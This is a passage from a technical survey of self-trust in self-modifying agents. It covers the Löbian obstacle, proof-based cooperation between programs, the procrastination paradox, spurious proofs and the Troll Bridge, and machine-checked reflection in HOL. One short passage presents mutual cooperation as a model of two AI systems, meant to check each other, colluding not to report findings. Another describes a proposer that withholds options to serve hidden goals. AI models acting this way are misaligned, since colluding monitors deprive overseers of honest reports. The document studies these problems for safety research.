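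Consistency would not be enough. The theory W from the first section is consistent, but it proves that it proves 0 = 1, so it proves that it proves good*(Y) for every Y. If N reasoned from W, it would accept any program that W proves takes the chocolate, including one that then accepts another program that refuses the chocolate.

N can't take the observer's last step. It can establish that each later program will have a proof, which is enough under its rule. One of Payor's examples shows that the general problem of trusting T remains. Suppose a program accepts Y when T proves that a proof of good*(Y) exists. To accept this program, N would need T to prove □□good*(Y) → □good*(Y) for every Y. If T proved this for a Y that refuses the chocolate, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove its own inconsistency. So N rejects a program that is safe if T is sound.

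Payor calls the approach brittle, because it depends on adding a layer of proof just before the next program searches for one. He thinks it adapts to every standard version of the tiling problem he has seen, but that is doubtful for the version in the draft, where building a successor is an ordinary action. In the chocolate problem, somebody tells the program when it is choosing a successor, and accepting one has no effects except through the successor's answers. The split rule needed the same separation. An agent in the registers' world would have to work out for itself which of the things it builds are successors, and show separately that building them does no harm.

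### Cooperation between copies

In the prisoner's dilemma, Löb's theorem helps. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

If the players are programs that can read each other's source code, a program can cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else, as Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out in 2004. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither designer gains by switching to a different program. But renaming a single variable in one copy would make both defect.

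Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program called DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation"). It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If the proofs are sound, no opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it.

It isn't obvious whether DUPOC cooperates with its own copy, because each program cooperates only if it first proves that the other will, which seems to require an endless series of proofs about proofs. For now, we ignore the limit on the length of the search and write C for the statement that DUPOC cooperates with its copy.

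1. □C → C. If there is a proof that DUPOC cooperates with its copy, then DUPOC finds it and cooperates. This comes from the code.
2. C. This follows from line 1 by Löb's theorem.

So the proof exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate. C is one of Henkin's sentences, which assert their own provability.

The programs don't need to have the same code. Suppose A cooperates exactly when T proves that B cooperates, and B cooperates exactly when T proves that A cooperates. If T proves that both cooperate, then it proves that each one does, so both cooperate. T can prove this implication, so Löb's theorem again shows that T proves both cooperate, and therefore both cooperate.

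There is also a way to get cooperation without Löb's theorem. Payor describes the idea as "cooperate when you can prove your opponents would cooperate if you did". Write A and B for the statements that the two programs cooperate. One way to express the idea is to let A hold exactly when T proves □A → B, and B exactly when T proves □B → A. Then T proves:

1. A → (□B → A). This is ordinary logic.
2. □A → □(□B → A). This joins a proof of A to the proof of line 1.
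3. □A → B. The second half of line 2 is the condition for B.
4. □(□A → B). T has proved line 3.
5. A. Line 4 is the condition for A.

The same steps with the names swapped give B. The agents cooperate because a proof that one of them cooperates meets the other's condition, and no step assumes that what T proves is true.

### Proof searches of limited length

A program that looks for a proof without any limit may never stop, so Critch and colleagues limit DUPOC to proofs of at most k characters. The size of the limit can change what a program does. CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. In one of their examples, CUPOD faces a program that always defects. With a limit of 10 characters, it can't write down the proof, so it cooperates and loses. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

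The argument for DUPOC's cooperation therefore needs a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of length, and Critch had published one in 2019. Write □ₖ for "T proves, in at most k symbols". Let φ[k] be a statement about the number k. The bounded theorem is:

If T proves that, for every k above some k₁, □ₖφ[k] → φ[k], then for every k above some k₂, T proves φ[k] in at most k symbols.

The supposition requires a single proof that covers all large k. Without this requirement, the theorem would imply that T proves every φ, true or false, because for any one k, T can prove □ₖφ → φ by checking every possible proof of up to k symbols. Such a check can take far more than k symbols, and each k needs a new one. For DUPOC, one short proof about its code covers every k, so for large enough k, it finds a proof of cooperation within its limit and cooperates with its copy.

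Critch's proof made four assumptions about the efficiency of the formal system T. The most demanding was that T can prove the existence of any proof of ℓ symbols using a number of symbols proportional to ℓ. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) fix a particular system, PA with two symbols for the actions. They prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, instead of assuming the proportional one. That proof takes up 96,000 of the 159,000 lines in their computer-checked version of the theory.

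A bound of ℓ¹⁶ is strong enough when k is large, because the argument applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with k, with a length that depends on the number of digits in k. Suppose ℓ is the number of binary digits. If k is about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, then ℓ¹⁶ is 10³², which exceeds the limit. If k is about 2²⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰, then ℓ¹⁶ is less than 10³⁷, which is well within it. Any polynomial works once k is large enough. The example also shows how little the theorem guarantees about a real computer, since Duclaux and colleagues show that a sufficient limit exists but don't calculate it.

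They also settle what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD with the same limit, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in one program gives the other. The formal system treats the two actions alike, so the swap turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit DUPOC, it must be the one that defects.

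Proving that a search fails is harder. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof, within k symbols, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So the search fails and the program defects, but T has no proof within k symbols that it does.

As a result, DUPOC's behaviour is unknown even against some friendly opponents. One of them defects if it finds a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DUPOC only because its search fails, and to cooperate in return, DUPOC would have to prove within its own limit that the search fails. Whether it can is tied to an open question about the length of the shortest proof in T that no proof in T of up to about k symbols reaches a contradiction.

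Bounded agents can therefore reach agreement through proofs about each other, so DUPOC's cooperation doesn't depend on infinite computing power. But the bounded theorem also applies to the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a successor acts on proofs of up to k symbols, and the parent has one proof, valid for every large k, that the successor's proofs are right about the pair 3 and 5. Then for large k, T also proves within k symbols that if the successor writes 3 and 5, it reaches the goal, so limiting proof length doesn't remove the parent's original problem. The parent could still check every possible proof up to one particular limit, but then it would be doing all of the successor's searching itself.

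### Why cooperation is weaker than trust

DUPOC's argument works because a proof that DUPOC will cooperate causes it to cooperate. The product of 3 and 5, however, would not change if there were a proof that writing them reaches the goal. The parent needs to know that no such proof exists, and Löb's theorem doesn't help with that.

DUPOC also doesn't have to trust proofs it hasn't seen. It finds one proof about one decision and acts on it, whereas a parent has to approve many future decisions at once.

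The argument can also lead to bad outcomes. If CUPOD plays against its copy, a proof that it defects would cause it to defect, so by the same two lines both copies defect. CUPOD, which cooperates by default, therefore does worse against itself than the program that defects by default. Cooperation that benefits the two programs may not benefit anyone else. Duclaux and colleagues use it as a model of collusion, in which two AI systems that are supposed to check each other agree not to report what they find.

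## When a valid proof leads to a bad choice

An agent that can trust its successors' proofs can still choose badly. It may put off a task forever because it trusts that a successor will do it, or it may take $5 instead of $10 because of a true theorem.

### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent's only goal is that somebody presses a button, at any time. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. Fallenstein and Soares describe how such an agent might reason. If it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have an argument that a later press is certain. The agent concludes that somebody will press the button either way, so it may as well wait. But the same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

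They also express this in terms of expected utility, using their agent with a suggester and a default action. The default is to press the button, which is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's next choice is worth. The agent may wait only if it proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing.

1. At the next step, the agent will either take the default action or have a proof that its choice is at least as good. This comes from the code.
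2. If it takes the default action, it presses the button, which is worth 1.
3. If it has a proof, its choice really is at least as good as pressing, so it is also worth 1. This assumes that what the agent proves is true.
4. Waiting is therefore worth 1, and the agent may wait.

Line 3 is the soundness assumption again. If the agent uses the same theory T at every step and T has this assumption as an axiom, T is inconsistent. Let P be "the agent presses the button when it gets the chance". The agent presses exactly when T doesn't prove that it will press later. Since all the steps are alike, P ↔ ¬□P, where □P means that T proves P. (Gödel used a sentence like this for his first incompleteness theorem.) An agent that trusts T can argue that if T proves P, then P is true, so T doesn't prove P. It follows that T doesn't prove P, and therefore that P is true. But this argument is itself a proof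 of P in T, so the agent waits, and P is false.

An agent that uses ZFC and doesn't assume its soundness will press the button. If ZFC proved P, the agent would wait, and ZFC could prove this from the agent's code and so disprove P. So if ZFC is consistent, it doesn't prove P. The agent's search for a proof runs out of time, and it takes the default action of pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, since an agent that can't rely on its future self has to press the button now. They conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

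The paradox matters for agents that have to achieve something, since the "∅ or G" rule lets an agent do nothing anyway.

### Which repaired theories allow endless waiting

In most of the repairs, the agents use a sequence of theories instead of a single one. Suppose agent n uses the theory Tₙ and presses the button unless Tₙ proves that a later agent will, and suppose each theory proves the next one sound.

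1. Reason in Tₙ about agent n + 1. By its rule, either it presses the button or Tₙ₊₁ proves that a later agent does.
2. In the second case, a later agent does press the button, because Tₙ₊₁ is sound.
3. So some agent after agent n presses the button.

Since Tₙ proves line 3, agent n waits. The same reasoning applies to every n, so all the agents wait, and every theory has proved something false.

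With a single theory, too much trust led to a contradiction. Here each theory trusts a different one, so the theories can be consistent, but they can't be true of the ordinary numbers. This is Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong's theorem, which Yudkowsky calls the Procrastination Theorem. In a nonstandard model, some agent does press the button, but that agent comes after every agent with an ordinary number.

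The theories whose trust is conditional (T₀, T₁ and so on) fail in this way. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, confirms this and identifies two repairs that avoid both the paradox and the Löbian obstacle.

Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories is one such case. If none of his agents ever pressed the button, each would have proved that a later agent would press it. That statement would be false, and a sound theory can't prove a false statement, so some agent must press the button. Line 2 of the argument fails here because each theory trusts the next only about statements that a calculation could refute, and "a later agent will press the button" isn't one of them.

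The other is the theory with the unspecified number κ. The natural translation of the goal requires an agent that acts at time t to prove that somebody presses the button by time t + κ. To wait, an agent at time 10 must therefore prove that somebody presses it by time 10 + κ. If κ is 0, that means by time 10, which waiting rules out. The agent can't prove that κ is greater than 0, so it presses the button, even if waiting one step would have some small advantage.

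A finite descent is also safe. An agent that uses T+3 can leave pressing the button to one that uses T+2, and so on down to T. The agent that uses T can't justify waiting any longer, so the agents put off the task for at most three steps.

The workshop summary says that the people involved were dissatisfied with both repairs but found it hard to say why. It proposes one test in which an agent's safety requirement is so strict that the agent wants to destroy itself, because it can't prove that its later actions will be safe. Agents that use a sequence of theories avoid this by rewriting themselves to use the next theory, but they would have to do so every time they examined their own code. An agent that uses κ can trust an exact future copy of itself. Yudkowsky thought that even this failed the spirit of the test, since the agent trusts its later self only because it is later.

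### Whether the paradox depends on infinite time

The argument needs an endless series of agents. If everybody knows that step 1,000 is the last, the agent at that step can't leave the button to anyone else, so it presses it. The earlier agents were then right to wait, and the delay did no harm if the goal doesn't depend on when the button is pressed. The paradox may therefore seem to be only a problem with infinity, since many methods of reasoning fail in infinite cases.

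A person considering the infinite case would still see at once that somebody has to press the button at a definite step. If a formal agent misses this, the formalism omits part of the reasoning that made the person confident. Rewording the goal as "at some step, somebody presses the button for the first time" doesn't restore that reasoning. The new goal is met whenever anybody presses the button, so the same argument lets the agent wait.

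A more effective change is to reduce the reward for each step of delay. If pressing the button is worth 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and 0.81 at the one after, waiting is worth at most 0.9. The agent can't prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing now, so it presses the button. Under the original goal, pressing was worth 1 however long the agents waited, but never pressing was worth 0. With shrinking rewards, the value falls gradually towards 0 as the delay grows, so there is no sudden drop for the agents to overlook.

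Shrinking rewards don't suit every goal. If the goal is for a civilisation to survive indefinitely, they imply that surviving for some finite time and then dying out is almost as good, which many people would reject.

Fallenstein and Soares returned to the paradox in their 2015 report, *Vingean Reflection*, as an intuitive example of what can go wrong when a system trusts its own reasoning too much. They see it as a reason for optimism that results about formal proof carry over to other kinds of reasoning, though they don't claim that the results must. Their reasons are that the paradox's informal version seems relevant beyond formal proofs, and that the paradox also affects a system that Christiano and others designed to use probabilities instead. One more system is limited evidence, but it shows that replacing proofs with probabilities isn't enough to remove the problem.

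### Successors with an added goal

A parent can be right to trust everything its successor does even if the successor is nearly useless. Suppose the goal G is that a patient recovers, and ∅ means the patient's condition stays the same. The parent considers a successor that treats a patient only after proving both G and an arbitrary extra condition B, that the treatment uses a prime number of pills.

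Any treatment that achieves both G and B achieves G, so if the successor acts, the patient recovers. If it doesn't act, the patient's condition stays the same. The parent can therefore prove "∅ or G" and approve the successor. But suppose the parent could have cured 80 patients out of 100, and only 20 of those 80 have a cure with a prime number of pills. The guarantee still holds for all 100 patients, even though the successor cures only 20 and leaves 60 untreated whom the parent would have cured.

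The successor can then build its own successor with another condition. If each new condition halves the number of patients cured, that number falls from 80 to below one after seven generations, even though every approval was valid. No later agent can justify removing a condition. For example, a successor that demands G and B can't approve one that demands only G, because that agent might cure a patient with a composite number of pills.

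An added condition can stop all activity immediately. In the example with two registers, the parent could approve a successor that also requires the first number to be odd. The only correct numbers are 2 and 6, so this successor never writes anything.

The criterion allows this because it sets a minimum standard for each outcome and gives an agent no credit for reaching G more often. Fallenstein and Soares's expected-utility criterion has the same problem, since it compares the new version of an agent only with a fallback policy. If the fallback has an expected utility of 0.5, a new version with 0.5 passes, even if the old version would have achieved 0.7 by not modifying itself.

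The added condition doesn't have to appear in the successor's rule. A proposer made by a drug company could suggest only cures that use the company's drug. The verifier would accept each suggestion because it comes with a valid proof. By withholding the other cures, the proposer would promote its own goal while leaving patients worse off.

To avoid this, the parent could choose whichever successor is most likely to reach G. This generally requires estimating how often each successor will find something to do, which the null outcome was meant to make unnecessary. The comparison is easier when two designs differ only in whether the verifier requires B. A proof of "G and B" is easily turned into a proof of G, so with the same proposer, the design without B can act whenever the other can. The parent can prove this without predicting any particular treatment, and should choose the design without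 B. This comparison doesn't help when B is hidden in a proposer that nobody understands.

### A theorem about taking the five

Other failures come from what an agent can prove about its own choice. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes an agent that faces a difficult decision and sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, take action *a*. The agent knows that its copy takes only actions it has proved safe, so it could apparently save time by doing the same. One reader objected that a reliable predictor could then tell the agent that it was about to take *a*. The agent would conclude that *a* was safe and take it. This would make the prediction true whatever *a* was, even though nobody had checked that *a* was safe. The summary therefore specifies that the copy must have decided on its own.

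An agent can mislead itself in a similar way without a predictor. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent may take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own code and how the world works. Its program searches for a proof that taking the five pays more than taking the ten. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. This looks safe because the ten is worth more.

Let S be the statement "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get nothing".

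1. If T proves S, the agent finds the proof and takes the five. This comes from the code.
2. If the agent takes the five, S is true. The agent gets $5, which makes the first half true. It doesn't take the ten, so the condition in the second half is false, which makes the second half true as well.
3. So □S → S.
4. T proves S, by Löb's theorem.

The agent finds this proof and takes the five. Researchers call the proof spurious, although every step is valid. T also proves "if I take the ten, I get $10". The two statements about the ten don't contradict each other, because in logic a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Together, they prove only that the agent doesn't take the ten.

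To decide, the agent needs to know what *would* happen if it took the ten, and it can't learn this from an ordinary logical conditional. More computing power makes the problem worse. If the agent can search only very short proofs, it doesn't find the spurious one and takes the ten. The bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that with a large enough limit on proof length, it finds the proof and takes the five.

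A programmer could give the agent a table that lists $5 for one action and $10 for the other. This works when the agent affects the world only through its chosen action. Writing such a table is harder when another part of the world depends on the agent's code, as when DUPOC's opponent reads it. An agent that treats itself as an ordinary part of the world also has no predefined boundary between itself and the rest of the world where its actual choice could be replaced with a different one.

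### Acting against proofs about one's own choice

The usual remedy is to have the agent first look for a proof that it won't take some action, and take that action if it finds one. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe".

Suppose T proves that the agent won't take the ten. Then the new rule makes the agent take it. T also proves this from the code, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore can't prove that the agent won't take the ten. It can't prove S either, because S and the fact that the ten pays $10 together imply that the agent won't take it. The agent finds no reason to take the five, so it takes the ten.

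If the searches are limited, the first has to cover slightly longer proofs than the second. Otherwise, the agent might find the proof of S but miss the slightly longer proof that it won't take the ten.

The drawback of the rule is that it can require the agent to do something terrible. Suppose a third option is to burn both notes. If the agent proves that it won't burn them, the rule makes it burn them. This never happens if T is consistent, but an engineer trying to make the agent safer might add the axiom "the agent never burns money". The agent would then prove in one line that it won't burn the notes, so it would burn them.

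The rule also interferes with trust in successors. Suppose a successor with this rule can write any pair of numbers in the registers, and both agents use T. To approve the successor, the parent has to prove that the successor won't write 3 and 5. But the successor can find the same proof, and the rule would then make it write 3 and 5. So if T is consistent, the parent can't prove that the successor is safe. A parent that uses T+1 can prove that T is consistent, and therefore that the successor's rule will never apply, but then each successor again needs a weaker theory than its parent. The designers could also exempt dangerous actions from the rule, if they can identify them all beforehand.

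### The Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a problem that this rule doesn't solve. An agent can cross a bridge and earn $10, or stay put and earn nothing. A troll under the bridge knows whether the agent's theory T is consistent. If the agent crosses and T is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses $10.

The agent first searches for a proof that it won't cross, and crosses if it finds one. Otherwise, it searches for a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, and stays if it finds one. If it finds neither proof, it crosses. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, the troll blows up the bridge".

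1. Suppose that T proves X and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. Because T proves X, the agent can have crossed only under the first step of its program. So T proves that it won't cross.
3. T can also confirm from the code that the agent found this proof and crossed. So T proves that it crosses, and T is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.
5. Lines 1 to 4 show that □X → X. By Löb's theorem, T proves X.

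The agent finds this proof and stays. If T is PA, nearly every mathematician would expect the bridge to be safe, and the agent has given up $10.

An agent that could act only after proving "∅ or G" would also stay, but for a simpler reason. To prove that crossing was safe, it would have to prove that T is consistent, and T can't prove its own consistency. The agent at the Troll Bridge crosses by default, without needing a proof of safety, and stays because it has proved that crossing leads to disaster.

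Those who consider this an error point out that crossing can't make arithmetic inconsistent. T was consistent or inconsistent before the agent reached the bridge, and the troll only reacts to that fact. Suppose the agent had a one in a thousand chance of using an inconsistent theory, whatever it did. Crossing would then be worth $9.98 on average (0.999 × $10 − 0.001 × $10), and staying would be worth nothing. The agent stays anyway because it treats its own crossing as proof that its theory is inconsistent.

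One can also defend the refusal as correct reasoning. Given this program, X is a theorem, and so is the statement that the agent crosses only if T is inconsistent. If the agent has proved X and still crosses, it has found a proof that it won't cross, so its reasoning has broken down. On this reading, the one in a thousand chance is the wrong figure to use, because the agent should consider what is likely given that it crosses, and an explosion is then certain. The agent also can't justify assuming that T is consistent, since it can't prove it.

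This defence shows that the theorem is true, but it is less convincing as a reason to stay. Crossing indicates an inconsistency only because the agent would otherwise have followed its proof and stayed. A program that crosses every bridge without reasoning about it faces the same troll and earns $10 if T is consistent. Its crossing is no evidence about T, because it would cross either way. A designer who is confident in PA and knows the troll's rule should prefer that program here, though it would be a poor choice for bridges in general.

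The designer can rely on the consistency of T because they reason from outside T. If the designer adds T's consistency to the agent's axioms, the agent can prove that the bridge is safe and will cross. But if the troll checks the enlarged theory instead of T, the same five-line proof applies to that theory, and the agent does not cross.

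## Adding sensors and checking the argument by computer

In the parent's first argument, the parent knows every fact about the world that its successor will use. A successor with a camera will learn and act on facts that the parent didn't know when building it.

### Why sensor readings break the first proof

Suppose a display beside the two registers shows the sum and the product that the two numbers must have. The parent can't see the display, but it can build a successor with a camera. The camera records 8 and 12. The successor adds this reading to T as a premise, proves that writing 2 and 6 reaches the goal, and writes them.

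T alone doesn't prove that 2 and 6 are right, because the display might have shown 9 and 20, which would require 4 and 5. So line 1 of the parent's argument, that T proves D(b) → G for whatever the successor does, is now false. The parent could read □ as "provable from T and the successor's readings", which makes line 1 true again. But then line 3 requires everything provable from T and the readings to be true, and this could fail if the successor could add any premise, because it might add a false one. Even a parent that reasons from T+1 has no axiom for this requirement, since the axiom in T+1 covers only proofs from T.

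### Readings as conditions

A crude fix is to put the reading into the criterion of action. Write R(r) for "the camera records r". The successor may do b only if its camera has recorded some r for which T ⊢ R(r) → (D(b) → G). This costs the successor nothing in what it can prove, because it can turn any proof that uses R(r) as a premise into a proof of the conditional. A parent that reasons from T+1 can now argue as follows, where ∃r means "for some r":

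1. B → ∀b (D(b) → ∃r (R(r) ∧ □(R(r) → (D(b) → G)))). Whatever the successor does, it has a reading and a proof that starts from that reading. This comes from the design.
2. ∀b ∀r (□(R(r) → (D(b) → G)) → (R(r) → (D(b) → G))). This is soundness for proofs from T, which T+1 has as an axiom.
3. B → ∀b (D(b) → G). The reading in line 1 is real, so line 2 gives D(b) → G.

The parent never needs to know what the display shows.

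The drawback is that the conditions accumulate. The successor can remember only that *if* its camera recorded such and such on these forty occasions, the lift is out of order on Sundays, and it must attach the same forty readings to every later conclusion that depends on the lift. It can leave out readings that a proof doesn't use, but a camera that records 10 megabits a second produces about 40 terabytes a year, and a general conclusion about the ward might depend on much of that. A successor's successor inherits all these conditions and adds its own. The criterion also has to specify in advance what counts as a reading, so a later machine that acquires a microphone, or accepts a report from another machine, needs a new criterion.

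### A model of the successor's world

It would be better for the parent to prove that everything the successor believes is true, including whatever it learns later. Tarski's theorem prevents a theory from defining truth for its own whole language, but a parent that reasons in set theory can define truth in a model, as long as the model is a set. The parent takes a set M in which all the axioms of T are true and the words about the environment have their actual meaning. In M, "the sum on the display" means whatever sum the display shows. The parent can define this without knowing the number, just as people can talk about the winner of tomorrow's race.

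The parent then proves by induction that each belief the successor forms is true in M:

- If the belief is an axiom of T, it is true in M because M is a model of T.
- If it is a sensor reading, the successor's code recorded it only because the sensor produced it, and M describes the actual sensor. So it is true in M.
- If the successor inferred it from earlier beliefs, those are true in M, and the rules of logic lead only from truths to truths.

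When the successor acts on its belief that D(b) → G, this belief is therefore true in M. Since M describes the action and the goal as they really are, b does lead to G. (M must contain only the ordinary numbers. Otherwise "the patient recovers one day" might be true in M because of a day that comes after every ordinary day.)

With this trust lemma, the successor can store "the sum is 8" as a plain belief and forget how it found out. A new microphone adds one case to the induction, in which the parent has to show that the microphone's readings are also true in M.

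### Larger universes for earlier ancestors

The parent still has to prove that M exists. If the successor's mathematics is PA, this is easy for a parent that uses ZFC, because the natural numbers are a model of PA and ZFC proves that they form a set. But a grandparent must prove that ZFC has a model, and ZFC can't prove this, since it would then prove its own consistency.

The grandparent needs an additional axiom, and the usual choice is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that cannot be reached by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. The sets built up below such a size form a model of ZFC, meaning that they satisfy all its axioms. The great-grandparent needs a model of both ZFC and the grandparent's axiom, so it needs two inaccessible cardinals. Each earlier ancestor needs one more. As in the descent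 from T+3, the first agent's axioms limit the number of generations.

Using models to descend requires even stronger axioms. Fallenstein and Soares note that a single strongly inaccessible cardinal is enough to show that every finite level above ZFC (ZFC+1, ZFC+2 and so on) is consistent. An agent that starts at ZFC+7 can rewrite itself seven times without assuming seven universes. The stronger axioms give the agent that builds models an argument that covers facts nobody has learned yet.

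### The 2014 model of an agent inside its world

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, in which Fallenstein and Soares presented their suggester and verifier, also deals with observations. In the framework they took from Orseau and Ring, the environment determines the probability of the agent's next policy from all its policies so far. The designers choose only the first policy. They pick one that is short enough to run on their machine and maximises expected total future utility, with later utility counting for less.

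Fallenstein and Soares reduce this to a single step. The agent makes one observation o from a finite set and takes one action a from another finite set. Nearly all of its knowledge about the environment is in the expected-utility function EU. The agent never has to calculate EU, but it must have a definition of EU in the language of set theory.

Their theorem makes precise the argument that justifies a rewrite by comparing fallback policies. T must prove two facts about the environment: that a installs the new version, and that the new fallback policy is at least as good as the old one. T must also have the uniform reflection schema for T′, the theory in which the new version checks its proofs. Then T proves that a is at least as good as the default, so the verifier accepts the rewrite.

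T and T′ can't be the same theory, even if the schema is restricted to the one kind of statement the proof needs. If they were the same, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that, after every observation, every action is at least as good as the new fallback action. The agent could trust its new version only by proving that the new fallback policy is the worst policy.

The theorem treats an observation in the crude way, as part of the statement to prove. There is only one step, so the conditions don't accumulate. But the new version's probabilities and utilities describe the situation after o and a, so their definitions must already include whatever the agent learned from o. In a long chain, somebody would have to supply new definitions at every step, and the theorem doesn't cover how to do this.

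Fallenstein and Soares call it unrealistic for an agent to reason about its physical environment in formal logic, though they think logic is a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of future versions of itself. They claim only that the agent can justify minor modifications that leave its architecture intact, provided the assumptions about the environment hold. They leave a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

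### Higher-order logic inside itself

The next step was to have a computer check such an argument. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used HOL4, a proof assistant. People construct formal proofs in the program, and a small trusted part, the kernel, checks every step. HOL4 uses higher-order logic (HOL), in which variables can stand for functions and properties as well as individual objects. Every expression has a type, such as "number" or "function from numbers to truth values". A type can also contain a variable, so one definition of "list" covers lists of numbers and lists of anything else.

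Fallenstein and Kumar describe a copy of HOL ("inner HOL") inside the proof assistant's own HOL ("outer HOL"). John Harrison had formalised HOL in this way in 2006, and Kumar and others had extended his work and proved inner HOL sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true in every model. Getting from soundness to "if φ is provable, then φ" requires a model in which φ means the same as it does in outer HOL.

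Their tool constructs this link automatically. Given a statement φ in outer HOL, it writes the copy of φ in inner HOL and builds a model whose numbers, functions and other objects are copies of the outer ones. Starting from the smallest parts of φ, it then proves that each part has the same meaning in the model as in outer HOL. For "the number after x", for example, it proves that the value in the model is the copy of the number after x. Once it has done this for all of φ, the soundness theorem gives the implication. The tool consists of about 1,800 lines of code and about 1,000 lines of proof script.

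The tool works without determining whether φ is true. For example, let φ(v) be "v is not the successor of any number", which is true for v = 0 and false for v = 1. The tool proves "if φ(v) is provable, then φ(v)" in both cases. For v = 1, the implication means that inner HOL doesn't prove this falsehood.

By Gödel's theorem, HOL can't provide all this without an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that outer HOL has a type that is larger than HOL's basic type of individuals and whose size is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. The tool builds the model from this type, so φ can't mention the type. Proofs in inner HOL can't use the same assumption, so the principle works only once.

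### The number of updates as a variable

Fallenstein and Kumar apply the principle repeatedly using model polymorphism, an idea from Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection*. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including its replacement mechanism, with a new version.

Let Safe(t, v) mean that the system v, and any versions it goes on to permit, behave safely for t updates. Let L(t) mean that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals (with L(0) requiring only enough room for the individuals). The initial system v₀ installs v only if HOL proves ∀t (L(t) → Safe(t, v)). The tool proves the following principle:

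If HOL proves ∀t (L(t) → Safe(t, v)), then ∀t (L(t+1) → Safe(t, v)).

The argument for v₀ is then:

1. Safe(0, v₀). The engineers check the system apart from its replacement mechanism.
2. Suppose that L(t+1) holds and that v₀ installs v. Then HOL proves the required statement about v, and the principle gives Safe(t, v).
3. So L(t+1) → Safe(t+1, v₀), because v₀ is safe until the first update and whatever it installs is safe for t more.
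4. ∀t (L(t) → Safe(t, v₀)). Line 1 covers t = 0 and line 3 covers every larger number.

Line 4 has exactly the form that v₀ requires of an update. A new version can therefore keep the same general mechanism, and its proof can use the same principle. If the engineers want a guarantee for three updates, they have to assume three inaccessible cardinals. They apply the proof about the first update with t = 2, the next with t = 1 and the last with t = 0. But the systems all prove the same statement from the same axioms, because t is a variable in that statement.

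The variable t has the same role as κ in parametric polymorphism, since it also falls by one at each step without anybody fixing its value. It is easier to interpret than κ because it counts updates. The drawback is that the engineers must accept the assumption L(t) for every t to conclude that the system is safe forever. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this holds in a model built from a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal with as many inaccessible cardinals below it as its own size. Set theorists study this assumption, but it is a strange one to need when showing that a file is safe.

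The reflection principles, the model of set theory and the principle for repeated updates are machine-checked. The operating system has not been built, so it has not been checked. Safe is a placeholder for any property of two numbers that contains no type variables, and Fallenstein and Kumar left the application to a real self-modifying system for later. The development doesn't include sensors, so the induction over readings has been argued only on paper.

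One aim of the work was to find out where the engineering difficulties lie. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, reports that the most important unforeseen difficulties came from HOL's type variables. A definition such as "list" has infinitely many instances, and the model has to interpret each of them. The tool matches only the finitely many instances that occur in φ, and it labels the copies so that objects of different types never become the same set. These problems do not appear in the theory of Vingean reflection. MIRI described toy models of agents inside HOL as the next goal.

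### Proof assistants that check themselves

Other researchers have approached the same limit because they want to trust proof assistants. Harrison used ordinary HOL Light, a relative of HOL4, to prove the soundness of a version of HOL Light's kernel without the axiom of infinity. He had to add an axiom that a large universe exists to prove the full kernel sound. The later Candle project, which provides a certified kernel for HOL Light, includes the universe as an explicit assumption in its soundness theorem.

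Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *HOL in HOL*, locate the boundary more exactly. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to study a simple version of HOL without type variables. Without an axiom of infinity, this logic has a model with one individual and two truth values. The model has two functions from individuals to truth values, four from truth values to truth values, and finitely many of every other type. Isabelle/HOL proves from this that the logic is consistent. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because a logic with this model can't express arithmetic.

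Isabelle/HOL can even add the infinite list of statements "there are at least *n* individuals", one for each *n*. Any proof uses only finitely many of them, and a large enough finite model makes those true. What it can't certify is a single axiom which states that some function on the individuals never gives the same output twice and yet misses one of them, as adding 1 does on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. No finite model satisfies this axiom. To prove the logic with this axiom consistent, Benzmüller and Kirchner add a universe of sets. It can be fairly small, because every type in their model lies within finitely many power-set steps of the natural numbers. (Fallenstein and Kumar knew that their inaccessible cardinal was more than a model of HOL requires.)

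A parent could therefore certify a successor that reasons without the axiom of infinity, and would need no extra axioms to do so. But that successor couldn't reason about numbers or proofs in general, so it would be useless as the next parent. Certifying any successor that meets Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement of at least PA does take extra axioms.

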